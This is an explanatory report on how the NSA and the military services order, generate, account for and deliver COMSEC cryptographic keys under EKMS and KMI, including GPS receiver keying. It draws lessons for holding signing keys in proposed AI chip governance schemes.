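# How the NSA Manages Cryptographic Keys, and What It Would Mean for Holding AI Chip Governance Keys

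## What COMSEC keys are and who controls them

Communications security (COMSEC) is the protection of government communications, including the equipment and keys that encrypt them. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cryptography, makes most of those keys and leads the two systems that manage them. The Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) dates from the 1990s and is being replaced in stages by the Key Management Infrastructure (KMI), a networked system. The armed services, the intelligence agencies, other federal agencies and some allies depend on these systems for the keys to their radios, satellite links, GPS receivers and the "identification friend or foe" equipment that aircraft use to recognize each other.

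### What a key does

A key is a string of random bits, commonly 128 or 256 in current ciphers. An encryption device combines the key with a message to produce output that looks like noise, which a receiver with the right key can turn back into the message. If the cipher is sound, an eavesdropper without the key can do little better than try keys one by one, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. Designers assume that an enemy will eventually obtain the device itself (the "end cryptographic unit" in COMSEC language), so secrecy has to depend on the key.

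A symmetric key, which COMSEC documents often call "traditional," is a secret that the sender and receiver both hold. An asymmetric key, which the same documents call "modern," is a pair of mathematically related numbers, one private and one public. The owner keeps the private key and can give the public key to anyone, because computing the private key from the public one is impractical. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the owner, and only the private key can decrypt it.

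The owner can also use a private key to compute a digital signature on a document. Anyone with the public key can then check that the owner signed the document and that not a single bit has changed since. The signature does not keep the document's contents secret. A private key used to produce signatures is called a signing key.

EKMS needs asymmetric keys to deliver symmetric keys in bulk. According to the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), each key processor (the certified device at a local office that generates, encrypts and decrypts keys) has two asymmetric keys of its own. It uses one, part of an NSA scheme named FIREFLY, to encrypt other keys before they are sent. The other, a Message Signature Key that NSA generates, signs the messages the office sends through the system. The government's key management therefore already includes signing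 keys, although most of the procedure exists for keys that have to stay secret at both ends.

### Why a shared secret needs an organization

A cryptonet is a group of devices that share a key. If a hundred radios have to talk to each other, loading one key into all of them is much simpler than giving every pair its own. Pairwise keys would mean 4,950 keys in total, and an operator who wanted to reach everyone would have to encrypt the message 99 times.

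The secret now sits in a hundred places, and an enemy can steal it from any one of them. If a single radio goes missing, the other 99 need a new key, and they have to change over together because a radio with the old key cannot talk to one with the new. Even if nothing goes missing, the longer a key stays in use, the more traffic a single theft exposes. Each key therefore has a cryptoperiod, the time for which a device may use it, after which a new key replaces it. COMSEC staff call this replacement supersession.

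Somebody therefore has to decide which radios belong to the net and when the key changes, and somebody has to know where every copy is. No cipher does this, and the radio operators can't, because none of them sees the whole net. Asymmetric keys reduce the work, since each device can have a private key that no other device shares, but somebody still has to establish who each public key belongs to and who may order a new pair.

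The U.S. Navy describes the government's approach as "centralized and local accounting and decentralized custody and protection." Central offices keep the records, and the keys are stored in many safes. The same rules cover encryption equipment and its manuals and other aids. Keys also carry the marking CRYPTO, which is a caveat, not a classification level. The marking applies to keys that authenticate information as well as keys that conceal it.

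### Who does what

NSA is at the top of the COMSEC hierarchy. It acts as executive agent for national policy on controlling COMSEC material, develops the cryptographic equipment, and produces and distributes most of the material that secures communications. Its Central Facility, with sites at Fort Meade and Finksburg in Maryland, makes keys in high volume, including those that local offices cannot generate themselves. NSA also runs a central office of record, which oversees COMSEC programs and checks that they comply with national policy.

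Below NSA, each military service has its own central offices. The Naval Communications Security Material System (NCMS) serves the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Military Sealift Command (the Navy's supply and transport fleet). It keeps the central record of who holds what, opens and closes accounts, writes the naval rules within national policy, sets audit standards and monitors security incidents. In 2013, the U.S. Army's *Welcome to the Key Infrastructure Management Team (KMIT)* described a team in the Communications Security Logistics Activity that gave EKMS logistics and technical support and helped plan the move to KMI.

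Each cryptonet has a controlling authority, the command responsible for setting it up and running it. This command, rather than NSA or the central office, normally decides how the net uses its key. For a voice net that forty ships share, it might be the fleet commander's staff. The controlling authority decides who holds the key, how long they use it and when they replace it. It also authorizes the issue and destruction of the key and evaluates any incident that may have exposed it.

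Only traditional keys have a controlling authority. For asymmetric keys, the Navy assigns the responsibilities to a command authority, an individual who manages these keys for a department, agency or command and appoints the "user representatives" who may order them. The roles probably differ because a private key belongs to one holder, so there is no net to direct and the main decision is who may order a key.

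Keys are held in COMSEC accounts. Each account is an administrative unit, identified by a six-digit number, that is answerable for everything it holds. The commanding officer is responsible for the account and appoints a manager in writing to run it, along with alternates who share that responsibility equally. Managers and alternates must be service members or civil servants. Contractors may help as clerks or witnesses under supervision, but the Navy allows only managers and alternates with formal training to access the account's key management computer and key processor. Any of them can be prosecuted under the espionage laws for breaking the rules.

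Accounts supply keys to local elements, the people who load them into equipment. Many local elements are work centers inside the same command, such as a ship's radio room. Others are separate units, such as an aircraft squadron, that draw keys from an account and issue them to their own members. If such a unit is outside the organization that owns the account, the two commands must first sign a letter of agreement. A unit may draw from only one account, so one manager is answerable for the keys it holds. The exceptions are units on the move, such as a squadron that deploys from its home base and needs keys from the account at its destination.

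Under EKMS, local elements never received electronic keys directly from NSA or the regional centers beneath it, but always through the account. KMI is starting to loosen this arrangement. In 2026, the U.S. Army's *'America’s Pacific Division' leads way in communications security modernization* described new devices that let COMSEC personnel in the field get keys directly from an NSA web storefront.

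On paper, separate bodies make the key, decide on its use, hold it and keep the records, but in practice one organization can have several of these roles. NCMS writes the Navy's COMSEC rules and is also the final authority for waiving them. It keeps the central record, monitors incidents, acts as controlling authority for some of the material, and serves as parent account for the offices of the Secretary of the Navy and the Chief of Naval Operations. In the Coast Guard, a single branch is service authority, command authority, evaluating authority and the immediate superior in charge of COMSEC oversight. Small organizations with few cleared specialists probably have little choice, but the overlap matters to outsiders who take the system as a model of independent checks, because the organizations that do the checking sometimes hold keys themselves.

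The Navy's manual also excludes material for the Two Person Control Sealed Authentication System. A separate instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets the rules for that material, and even the Navy's central office of record has no authority to decide what should be done with it.

### From paper keys to KMI

For most of the Cold War, keys were printed lists of settings or, later, strips of punched tape in canisters. The COMSEC Material Control System, which replaced an older system for registered publications in the 1970s, distributed them around the world, and each service had its own central office to order and count them. The work was labor-intensive and had stretched the system to capacity. Paper keys were also easy to copy, and the Walker spy ring, exposed in 1985, had sold Navy keys to the Soviet Union for years.

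A second pressure came from the services' need to fight together. After the Defense Reorganization Act of 1986, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told NSA and two other defense agencies to design a common architecture for key management. Trouble getting compatible keys to different services in Panama in 1989 and in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened the case for it. The resulting system, EKMS, automated the ordering, generation, distribution and accounting of keys, and let local accounts generate many of their own. In 2017 the Navy still used the older name, "COMSEC Material Control System", for the whole apparatus of production facilities, depots, record offices and accounts, with EKMS as the automation inside it.

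KMI also manages hard-copy keys, according to the U.S. Marine Corps page *Key Management Infrastructure* (last updated March 2024). People often delivered electronic keys by hand too. The U.S. Army's *Special delivery no longer needed for COMSEC keys* (2025) says COMSEC staff traditionally loaded them onto a portable fill device, which someone carried to the site.

NSA delivers KMI in stages called capability increments. Most of the official record on them comes from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports to Congress each year on how new systems perform. Capability Increment 2 (CI-2) had two "spirals." DOT&E described Spiral 1 as running its central web services from a single NSA site, with client computers at accounts around the world. Spiral 2 enhanced the software in three deliveries called Spins 1, 2 and 3, and Spin 3 completed the increment, according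 to DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)* article for fiscal 2019. DOT&E also reported that NSA's acquisition executive authorized full deployment of CI-2 in November 2019 and a year later approved Milestone B, the formal start of development, for the next increment.

That next increment, CI-3, matters most for the future of EKMS. The program office began work on it in July 2021 and planned eight software releases. In April 2022 it announced a six-month delay, which DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)* article for fiscal 2022 attributed to late hardware deliveries and configuration problems. NSA expanded the contract in January 2023, raising the number of releases to ten, and reset the program's baseline that September. The schedule in DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)* article for fiscal 2023 placed the full deployment decision in fiscal 2027, which began on October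 1, 2026.

EKMS has remained in use even after CI-2 was fully deployed. Accounts worldwide received KMI client computers, but the upper layers of EKMS (NSA's Central Facility and the intermediate centers that the services help run) kept delivering keys. CI-3 is supposed to take over that delivery. In fiscal 2022 the plan was for CI-3 to "subsume" it, but a year later DOT&E wrote only that NSA intended CI-3 to be "transition capable" for it, a weaker commitment that may mean the switchover itself comes later.

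A web page that NSA still had online in July 2026 describes the EKMS Central Facility as a working supplier of electronic keys and certificates. The page is undated, but it refers to the Department of War, a name the Pentagon adopted in September 2025, so someone has edited it since then, though not necessarily the lines about keys. The facility was probably still in service in 2026, about two decades after the designers of EKMS might have expected to eliminate paper keys.

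### Why compare these keys with keys for AI chips

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would have chips run only firmware that carries a valid signature, or keep working only while they have a signed license. Whoever holds the signing key could permit a data center full of chips to operate or let its licenses lapse, and a thief with a copy of the key could sign whatever the chips would accept. A chip governance key is easier to manage than a radio key in one respect, because the chips need only the public key and nobody has to deliver a secret to thousands of devices. But a single private key has authority over every chip that trusts it. Deciding who may keep that key, who may order its use and who inspects the keeper is more an organizational problem than a cryptographic one. The COMSEC system is one of the few cases where a government has had to solve this problem at scale and has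 published much of how it did so.

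## How keys are ordered and generated

Suppose a fleet commander's staff is setting up its voice net for forty ships. The staff is the net's controlling authority, but somebody else usually makes the key. Under EKMS, the request goes up through a hierarchy of four "tiers," and the finished key comes back down.

### The four tiers of EKMS

Tier 0 is the NSA's Central Facility. It manages all kinds of keys, and staff at its underground Finksburg site handle paper keys and the keys for secure telephones.

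Tier 1 sits between the NSA and the accounts. According to the U.S. Navy, it has two primary sites, at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas and Fort Huachuca in Arizona. The Army, Navy, Air Force, NSA and Joint Staff manage the tier together. Staff there keep central accounting records, register accounts and manage their privileges. The plan was for Tier 1 to also generate many of the traditional keys for large nets. In 2017 the Navy still described this in the future tense, so it isn't clear how many keys the sites were generating by then.

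Tier 2 consists of the COMSEC accounts. Most have an ordinary PC running accounting software, connected to a key processor. The PC keeps the records and stores encrypted keys. The key processor does the cryptography and loads fill devices. A few accounts have the PC but no key processor, so they cannot receive keys electronically.

Tier 3 consists of the local elements, such as a ship's radio room. They have fill devices but no key processor. They share their account's identity number, so the central offices treat them and the account as the same party.

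An account can receive keys from Tier 0, Tier 1 or another account, and it can make many of its own, so the tiers are not a strict hierarchy.

### From request to finished key

The fleet staff orders keys by "short title," which works like a catalog number for a set of keys. In the U.S. Navy's example, USKAT D 2333 BC 18, the short title is USKAT D 2333, the edition is BC and the serial number is 18. One edition usually contains many keys. Punched tape has a two-letter code printed beside the short title. The code AA means 31 different keys, with one copy of each, and each key is good for 24 hours. The staff might therefore order a month of daily keys for the voice net.

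A new net has no short title, and only a "short title assignment requestor" can ask for one and request the first key under it. An ordering privilege manager grants the requestor this right, and the account that will generate the key must have the right on file. Once the short title exists, the parties on its list of authorized IDs can order more key under it and change its distribution profile, which is presumably the list of accounts that receive the key.

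Every party that performs a key management function has an EKMS identity number, which NCMS assigns for the naval services. A privilege certificate manager then issues the party a certificate listing what it may do. Both the certificate and the party's message signature key include the manager's identity number, so whoever receives a signed order can trace who granted the sender's privileges.

The Navy describes these roles but not the software's internal checks, so some of the following steps are inferences. For the forty ships, the order would go roughly like this:

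1. The controlling authority decides that the net needs a key, which accounts should have it and how long each key will last.
2. The short title assignment requestor sends the generating site a request, signed with a message signature key.
3. The generating site checks the signature and looks up the requestor's right to order.
4. The site generates the edition and assigns its status as the controlling authority dictates. A new edition would normally start in "reserve," which means that ships may hold it but not use it yet.
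5. The site encrypts a copy for each of the forty accounts and sends it.

The operator of the key generator has no authority to start a new net key, and the requestor does not need access to the generator. A corrupt requestor can order a key but still needs an account to receive it. The ordering roles do not prevent a corrupt operator from copying keys as the generator makes them.

The separation has other limits. An ordering privilege manager can appoint more ordering privilege managers, so someone who stole one manager's identity could give many other people the right to order keys. The role definitions also don't stop one organization from holding several of the roles.

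### Ordering a modern key

The route for a modern (asymmetric) key is shorter. The command authority decides what each user representative may order. Suppose an office needs a key for its Secure Terminal Equipment, a telephone that encrypts classified calls. The user representative places the order with a six-digit code for the organization and specifies the identifying details that will become part of the key. The telephone at the other end displays those details during a secure call.

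Anyone authorized to order one of these keys therefore has some control over how a telephone identifies itself. A dishonest user representative could probably make one office's telephone appear to be another's without access to a key generator.

Sometimes the first key is only a "seed key," which the equipment converts into a working key by calling the Central Facility. The facility then issues a notice listing the seed keys it has converted. If a thief had copied the seed key in transit and used it first, the account would presumably see a conversion it hadn't made.

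### How FIREFLY lets two parties share a secret

The U.S. Navy defines FIREFLY as a key management protocol that uses public-key cryptography, but does not give the mathematics. Two parties exchange "credentials" and then "cooperatively generate the same session key," a temporary key for one communication. Diffie-Hellman, a public method from 1976, is one way to do this, but FIREFLY may work differently.

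Two parties, Alice and Bob, agree on a prime number p and a base g, both of which can be public. Alice picks a secret number a and sends Bob g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. Bob picks a secret number b and sends Alice g^b mod p. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p.

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, Alice sends 8 and Bob sends 19. Alice computes 19^6 mod 23 and Bob computes 8^15 mod 23, and both get 2. An eavesdropper could find the secrets here by trial and error, but not if p were hundreds of digits long.

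Alice can't tell from this calculation who is at the other end. An impostor could send her his own number and share a secret with her. Public systems usually solve this with a certificate, a statement that links a public key to its owner and is signed by an authority both sides trust. The same problem is probably one reason modern keys come from NSA. If every account could issue them, one corrupt manager could issue a key in somebody else's name.

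In EKMS, each key processor uses its FIREFLY key to create credentials, which other accounts can get from a directory. A sender can then encrypt a batch of keys for that processor. The credentials expire a month after their first use or at the end of the FIREFLY key's cryptoperiod, whichever comes first, and staff at Finksburg remove the old ones.

"Traditional" and "modern" don't quite match "symmetric" and "asymmetric." The Navy counts "netted" FIREFLY keys as traditional, probably because a whole net shares them and a controlling authority has to manage them.

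### What an account may generate itself

The U.S. Navy encourages accounts to make their own operational and test keys. A key processor needs a file called the KG Rules to make them. NSA produces this file and sends it to accounts electronically, and the manager has to load each new version within 30 days. The rules let the processor make keys for existing and new equipment, so they probably specify the key length and format for each device.

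An account may generate keys up to the highest classification it may hold. It may generate only keys that it tracks itself, unless its service authority (NCMS for the Navy) approves others. Keys that the central office of record must track from production to destruction therefore normally come from a higher level.

Generating keys locally is faster, and fewer people handle a key made close to its users. The Navy advises the commander of a carrier strike group to generate traffic keys and send them by radio to the group's ships, encrypted with a start-up key that the ships already share. If one ship loses a traffic key, the commander can make another without waiting for one from Maryland.

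The commander who directs the generation of a key in the field is also its controlling authority. The same command decides that it needs a key, generates it and controls its use, so ordering and generating are mostly no longer separate. The central office doesn't track the key, so if a copy goes missing, the account is probably the only party that could notice. This may be acceptable for a small net that uses the key for a few days, but it would be a poor way to manage a key with thousands of holders.

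The Navy gives few reasons for central generation. It mentions only keys that accounts can't make and keys that must come from Tier 0 "for other reasons." One likely reason is that punched tape needs production machinery that ships don't have. For a large net, a central record of every copy is also probably worth the delay.

An account can also convert a paper key to an electronic one by reading it into its processor. The controlling authority has to approve if the manager sends the electronic key outside the command, because the Navy regards this as reproducing the key.

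### The keys that protect EKMS itself

A new key processor needs its own starting keys to join EKMS, and the account requests them from NCMS. The manager loads a FIREFLY key and a message signature key from small memory devices shaped like door keys, then backs up the database. The account records both keys as destroyed, because the processor now holds them, and the manager can erase the memory devices. The processor also needs its privilege certificate before the account can work normally.

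Because the message signature key comes from NSA, the private key exists outside the processor before the account uses it. Anyone who copied it at the Central Facility or on the way could later sign as the account. Designers of newer systems often avoid this risk by having the device generate its own key pair and release only the public key.

The processor also makes internal keys that operators never handle directly. One of them, the local key encryption key, encrypts the database on the PC, so a thief who stole the hard disk could not read the keys on it. This key lasts three months, and a manager has to start its replacement by hand. The U.S. Navy calls the replacement a changeover and allows at most 92 days between changeovers. The processor re-encrypts the database each time, and large accounts may schedule changeovers more often to make each one shorter.

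If a key processor fails or has to go back for recertification, its replacement must be able to read the old database. The account keeps recovery keys, REINIT 1 and NAVREINIT 2, for this purpose, and each changeover creates a new NAVREINIT 2. The Navy requires accounts to track the recovery keys within the COMSEC system, which makes sense because they can help reopen everything the account has stored.

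User keys control who can operate the equipment. System administrators and operators use different kinds. An account needs at least two administrators, normally the manager and the primary alternate. Managers must change the processor's PINs every 90 days.

The manager must update the FIREFLY key at least once a year. The request is electronic, and no physical key has to travel. The account must first process any batches of keys still waiting for it, presumably because the updated processor couldn't open them. If the manager forgets the update, the Central Facility and the central office of record lack current credentials for the account and may be unable to send it keys. The Navy strongly encourages ships to do the update before a deployment if the key would otherwise expire at sea.

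### KMI's core and client nodes

In KMI, NSA's central web services run on "core nodes," and the accounts have "client nodes." According to DOT&E's fiscal 2013 article, the core nodes, also known as the Storefront, do the background processing to generate keys and other cryptographic products. Spiral 1 had the core nodes at one site, but by fiscal 2022 DOT&E referred to NSA "sites."

A client node includes an ordinary computer, a network encryptor, a printer, a barcode scanner and two pieces of custom hardware. One, the Advanced Key Processor, can generate keys autonomously, so accounts can still make their own. The other, the user token, proves who the user is and gives access according to their role.

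Ordering is more uniform than under EKMS. According to the Department of Defense's *2016 Major Automated Information System Annual Report*, one aim of CI-2 was to provide web-based ordering, distribution and accounting for all key types. The system also had to check that users received the product they had requested. Spiral 1 only had to serve clients over SIPRNET, the military's network for Secret information. Spiral 2 also had to serve them over the military's unclassified network, the public Internet and the telephone network. A COMSEC custodian at Fort Bragg told Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, that his staff could get products to the field much faster than before, though this is only one user's impression.

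KMI also identifies users more precisely than EKMS, in which one identity number can stand for a whole organization. KMI maintains public-key certificates for managers, users and devices, along with lists of revoked certificates and compromised keys, so NSA can withdraw one person's certificate without cutting off the whole account. KMI must also archive these certificates and lists so that people can still access the protected information years later.

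The disadvantage is that accounts around the world depend on the same core nodes for central orders. The Department of Defense required KMI to be available at least 99.8 percent of the time, which allows about 17.5 hours of downtime a year. Its goal was 99.99 percent, which allows less than an hour. During an outage, an account with an Advanced Key Processor could presumably still make keys for its own nets.

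### What the theft of each component would expose

The consequences in this table are inferences from what each component does. They assume that the thief can use what he has stolen, which the devices' tamper protection would make difficult.

| Component | What a thief could probably do |
|---|---|
| Traffic key for one net | Read the net's messages from that key's cryptoperiod, and send false ones while it is in effect |
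| Account's FIREFLY key | Open intercepted batches of keys sent to the account, and so reach every net whose keys are inside |
| Account's message signature key | Send orders and reports in the account's name, within its privileges |
| Local key encryption key, with a copy of the database | Read the keys that the account has stored |
| Recovery keys, with a copy of the database and a key processor | Rebuild the account's database and use its keys |
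| EKMS user key or KMI token, with its PIN and access to the equipment | Do whatever that user's role allows |
| Signing key of an ordering privilege manager | Give accomplices the right to order keys |
| Central Facility or KMI core nodes | Copy keys for many nets before their users receive them, and issue keys under false identities |

The theft of a FIREFLY key could also expose material encrypted before the theft. In the Diffie-Hellman example, anyone who learns Alice's secret number can combine it with Bob's public one and compute their shared key. If FIREFLY uses the same secret for many exchanges, an enemy who has recorded a year of encrypted batches could decrypt all of them after a single theft, and replacing the key would not protect them. Many public protocols avoid this by using a new secret for each exchange and then deleting it. The one-month limit on FIREFLY credentials may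 serve a similar purpose, but the U.S. Navy doesn't explain the limit.

A stolen key for signing messages can't be used to read old messages, and it becomes useless once recipients stop accepting its signatures. The same would be true of a chip governance key, but the recipients would be thousands of chips, and someone would have to make every one of them reject the old key.

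## How keys reach the equipment that uses them

After a generating site makes the fleet's voice key, forty ships still have to get it into their radios. COMSEC staff call a readable key "red" and an encrypted one "black." Anyone who handles a red key on the way could copy it and leave the original in place, so the copying might go unnoticed. Newer delivery methods either encrypt the key before anyone carries it or don't need a person to carry it.

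### Couriers

The oldest method is to put printed keys or punched tape in a package and send it. In the U.S. Navy, the key's classification determines who may carry the package. Secret and Top Secret keys may travel only with the military's courier service, State Department couriers, or people an organization has cleared and appointed. Confidential keys may also go by registered mail, if the package never enters a foreign postal system. Unclassified keys may go by American commercial carrier within the United States and its territories, if the carrier tracks the package and gets a signature.

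The sender puts the key in two opaque wrappers. The inner one shows the classification and a warning that only the account manager may open it. The outer one must not show that it contains a key. If a key changes at least once a quarter, a package may contain no more than four editions of it, and the sender has to stagger larger shipments. The theft of one package of monthly editions would therefore expose about four months of traffic.

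Couriers must keep keys in their personal custody at all times, but they don't normally carry weapons. A courier whose flight is delayed may keep the keys overnight in a hotel room if there is no secure storage nearby. The Navy allows airdrops if a cleared person controls the package until it leaves the aircraft and authorized people can recover it immediately.

At the destination, an operator pulls the tape through a reader, which passes the key to the equipment or to a portable loader. The instructions for the SPENDEX-40 secure telephone, quoted by Crypto Museum, a website about historical cipher machines, required users to destroy the tape segments at the end of each cryptoperiod and erase the loader after filling the telephone.

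The one large advantage of all this handling is that it doesn't need a working network. A ship with several months of tape on board can keep changing keys after losing every link to shore.

### Encrypting one key with another

For electronic delivery to an account, the sender encrypts, or "wraps," the traffic key (the key that will encrypt messages) under a second key, called a key-encryption key:

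B = E_K(T)

Here T is the traffic key, K is the key-encryption key, E is the encryption method and B is the black key that travels. A receiver who has K decrypts B to recover T.

Suppose T is 10110110 and K is 01101101. A toy cipher compares them bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, so B is 11011011. Comparing B with K in the same way gives back T. This cipher is unsafe if anyone uses K twice, because an eavesdropper can compare the two black keys to see which bits of the two traffic keys differ. Real systems use a stronger cipher, but they also use K both to encrypt T and to recover it from B.

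Now suppose all forty ships have the same K. The fleet staff can broadcast B once, every ship recovers T, and the staff can do the same tomorrow with a new traffic key. But if an enemy captures one ship's equipment and extracts K, he can unwrap every later key as well. The staff then has to get a new K to the other 39 ships by some other route.

Alternatively, each ship could have its own K. The staff would have to send forty black keys at every change, but it could exclude the captured ship by not sending it one. EKMS delivers keys to accounts this way, since each key processor has its own FIREFLY key.

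Wrapping helps only if K is already in place and is kept separate from B. The U.S. Navy requires senders to ship an encrypted traffic key and its key-encryption key in separate packages. K must also be classified at least as high as the key it protects, except in an emergency.

K can itself be wrapped under another key, but the last key in that chain has to arrive some other way. A manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes how this worked in some older military telephone switches. A "Z-key" encrypted all the other keys in the switch. When the Z-key's cryptoperiod ended, the switch decrypted each stored key with the old Z-key and re-encrypted it with the new one. Someone always had to load the new Z-key from a portable device.

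Electronic delivery of the fleet's voice key removes the need for a courier to carry it across the ocean, but people at the account still have to get the key from their processor to the radio room. If the key is Top Secret, the Navy requires two authorized people to take it out of the processor.

### Fill devices

The last step in delivering a key usually involves a fill device, which plugs into the equipment. The U.S. Army's *Key Management* page describes the Simple Key Loader, a small, rugged model, as the interface between the account's software and end cryptographic units. According to Crypto Museum, fill devices also carry other things a radio needs, such as frequency-hopping tables, cryptographic algorithms and software updates.

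Someone might carry the loader down a corridor or across the world. According to the U.S. Army's *The keys to protecting the Army's firepower* (2024), moving keys this way caused delays, endangered couriers and gave adversaries a chance to intercept the keys. The Army also has a smaller loader that clips onto a radio. The U.S. Army's *Special Forces get a small yet powerful cyber support device* says soldiers can use it to give their "remaining radios" a new key quickly, presumably after losing a radio. The planned successor to the Simple Key Loader was to store more than 10,000 keys, which would make it much more valuable to a thief than a canister of tape.

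Whether the person with the loader can copy a key depends on the equipment receiving it. If a radio accepts only red keys, the loader has to send the key in red form even if it stored it in black form, and a recording device on the cable could capture it. This is probably one reason for restricting who may load keys. The U.S. Navy lets only cleared and designated U.S. citizens load classified American keys, unless NSA grants a waiver. Non-U.S. personnel may load allied keys and unclassified American ones.

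Equipment also takes on the classification of the key loaded into it, so a radio with a Secret key needs the same protection as a Secret document. Most newer equipment has a removable ignition key or a PIN, and generally counts as unclassified again once the operator removes the ignition key and stores it elsewhere.

### Rekeying over a radio link

In over-the-air rekeying, the station that controls a net wraps the next traffic key and sends it to the net's radios over the link they already use. The radios unwrap it, so nobody has to visit them. The military adopted this method in the late 1980s. One device for it was the KYX-15, which Crypto Museum describes as a 1.5-kilogram unit that could generate keys locally and send them to radios.

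A U.S. Navy net control station may rekey the circuits under its control without special permission, but it needs approval from a key's controlling authority to send that key to other units over a secure circuit for use elsewhere. An operator at the receiving end may be able to draw the key out into a fill device and load it into other equipment, so people can end up handling it again.

In an emergency, a commanding officer may approve the transfer without anyone else's consent, but only to units already authorized to hold the key. He must then tell the controlling authority which key he passed and to whom, so that the authority knows whom to warn if the key has to be replaced.

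A radio that is switched off, jammed or out of range when the new key is sent will miss it. The radio then drops out of the net at the changeover, and someone has to bring a fill device to load the key.

### Benign fill

Benign fill is NSA's term for distributing keys so that people never have access to the readable form. The end cryptographic unit has its own key-encryption key or private key, which it uses to decrypt the traffic key internally. A courier, a fill device or an ordinary network can therefore carry the encrypted (black) key, and could lose or delay it but couldn't read it.

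The key is still at risk at both ends. Staff at the generating site could copy it before they wrap it. A thief could also take a unit apart and try to defeat its tamper protection, and if forty radios share the traffic key, he only has to succeed with one.

The U.S. Air Force's *Information Systems Security Program* (2019), a budget paper for fiscal 2020, attributes to NSA the more ambitious aim of making key distribution totally "man-out-of-the-loop," from the key's generation in the key processor to its loading into the end cryptographic unit. The stated reason is that people who transport or load a key can compromise it or interrupt its delivery.

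This goes further than benign fill, where a person carrying a black key can still fail to arrive. But delivery then depends on a network, which can also fail. It also changes only how keys are delivered, so people would still decide who gets a key, run the equipment that makes it and build the devices that receive it.

The same paper describes a different approach for small platforms that transmitted without encryption. The Air Force was developing a miniature device called Mini Crypto that would generate its own keys, so nobody would have to deliver or load them in advance. Operators would also be able to add or remove users as the situation changed. The paper lists no further work on the device for fiscal 2019 or 2020.

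A budget paper shows only what the Air Force wanted. In March 2024, the U.S. Marine Corps page on KMI still described standard fill devices as the way to load electronic keys into encryption systems.

### Over-the-network keying

KMI's newer tools send encrypted keys over computer networks to users far from the account. One is the Intermediary Application, or iApp, which the Navy developed with some Army money. The U.S. Army reported in 2024 that iApp supported more than 200 organizational elements, and a program official said that users no longer had to go to a KMI account manager.

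The same article describes how Typhoon Khanun caused a KMI outage at the 78th Signal Battalion in Camp Zama, Japan, in August 2023, which cut off the battalion's usual supply of hand-carried keys. Staff in Okinawa used iApp to send the keys instead. This was a success for network keying, as the Army says, but it must have depended on a working connection between Okinawa and Camp Zama. If the storm had cut that connection too, the battalion would have had only the keys it already held.

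A second tool, CHIMERA, manages network encryptors from three manufacturers through one interface. An operator can transfer keys between devices, get immediate confirmation and see which keys are about to expire. This saves a lot of travel, but anyone who took over the operator's computer might be able to disrupt many encryptors at once.

For equipment that isn't on a network, the Army has turned to a fill device that can connect to one. The Next Generation Load Device-Medium can perform over-the-network keying and download software remotely, according to Breaking Defense (2021). The same article reported that General Dynamics Mission Systems and Sierra Nevada Corporation would share the initial development contract. The U.S. Army conducted a user assessment of the device in February 2026. In May 2026, Bailey (2026), in *America’s Pacific division keys in COMSEC modernization*, reported that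 the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii was adopting the new approach to key delivery. With direct access to NSA's storefront, the device removes the need to carry keys from the account, but a soldier still has to connect it to the radio.

The following comparison is mostly inference from how each method works.

| Method | Where the key is readable | Who could copy it | If the network is down |
|---|---|---|---|
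| Courier with paper or tape | Everywhere from the printer to the radio | Couriers, account staff and operators | Delivery continues |
| Encrypted delivery to an account | Generating site and the account's key processor | Staff at either end | The account uses stored keys, makes its own or receives encrypted media |
| Fill device with a red key | Loader, cable and radio | Anyone who controls the loader | Loading continues |
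| Over-the-air rekeying | Net control station and radios | Control station staff, or an eavesdropper who has K | Radios miss the change and need a fill device |
| Benign fill | Generating site and inside the end unit | Generating staff, or someone who defeats the unit's tamper protection | A person can still bring the black key |
| Over-the-network keying | As for benign fill if the end unit does the decryption, otherwise also in the loader | The same people, plus the loader's user if it puts out red keys | No new keys arrive until the link returns or someone brings them |

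### Military GPS receivers

GPS satellites broadcast an open signal for civilians and encrypted signals, which are harder to jam or fake, for military users. A military receiver needs a current key to use the encrypted signals. Steven Murdoch, a professor of security engineering at University College London, explains in Inside GNSS's *The Empty Field that Wasn’t* (2026) that a receiver without one falls back to the civilian signal. The U.S. military has hundreds of thousands of these receivers in vehicles, aircraft, weapons and soldiers' hands, and many more belong to allies.

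Early military GPS receivers used classified red keys on paper tape. A manager at Rockwell Collins, which made the receivers, told FlightGlobal that distributing the tape was "very expensive." The Pentagon then required every receiver delivered after October 1, 2002 to contain a Selective Availability Anti-Spoofing Module (SAASM), a tamper-resistant component that accepts unclassified black keys and decrypts them internally. SAASM is a large-scale use of benign fill. Because the keys are unclassified, the Navy's loading restrictions apparently would not prevent an allied soldier from loading them.

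Someone still has to load the first keys. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Military Global Positioning System (GPS) Cryptokey Loading Compliance* (2018) told users to load one key, the BKAUPD, every year. It also told them to load a "Black Group Unique Variable," or BGUV, which lets the receiver get later keys over the air. That order has expired, but its replacement, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Use of Selective Availability Anti-Spoofing Module (SAASM) Encryption* (2026), lists both keys as current, along with a third called BCVM. It also warns that upgrading the standard handheld receiver's software erases its keys, so units must plan to load them again.

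The public account of over-the-air delivery comes mainly from an Air Force officer's briefing, Tyley (2015), in *Over-the-Air Distribution (OTAD) Update*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operators of the satellites put the next black key in the navigation message, the slow stream of data that the satellites send to all receivers.
2. A receiver that is switched on and has a good daily key picks up the black key, and its security module decrypts it.
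3. If the receiver was off or has run out of keys, its user has to get the next one from a COMSEC custodian.

According to Tyley, rekeying takes 12.5 minutes once a month, with no paper tape, no stored keys and no need to touch the receiver. That matches the time the satellites take to send the full navigation message, which has 25 frames of 1,500 bits. At 50 bits per second, each frame takes 30 seconds. A receiver that has just missed the frame it needs has to wait for the whole cycle.

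#### Receivers in allied hands

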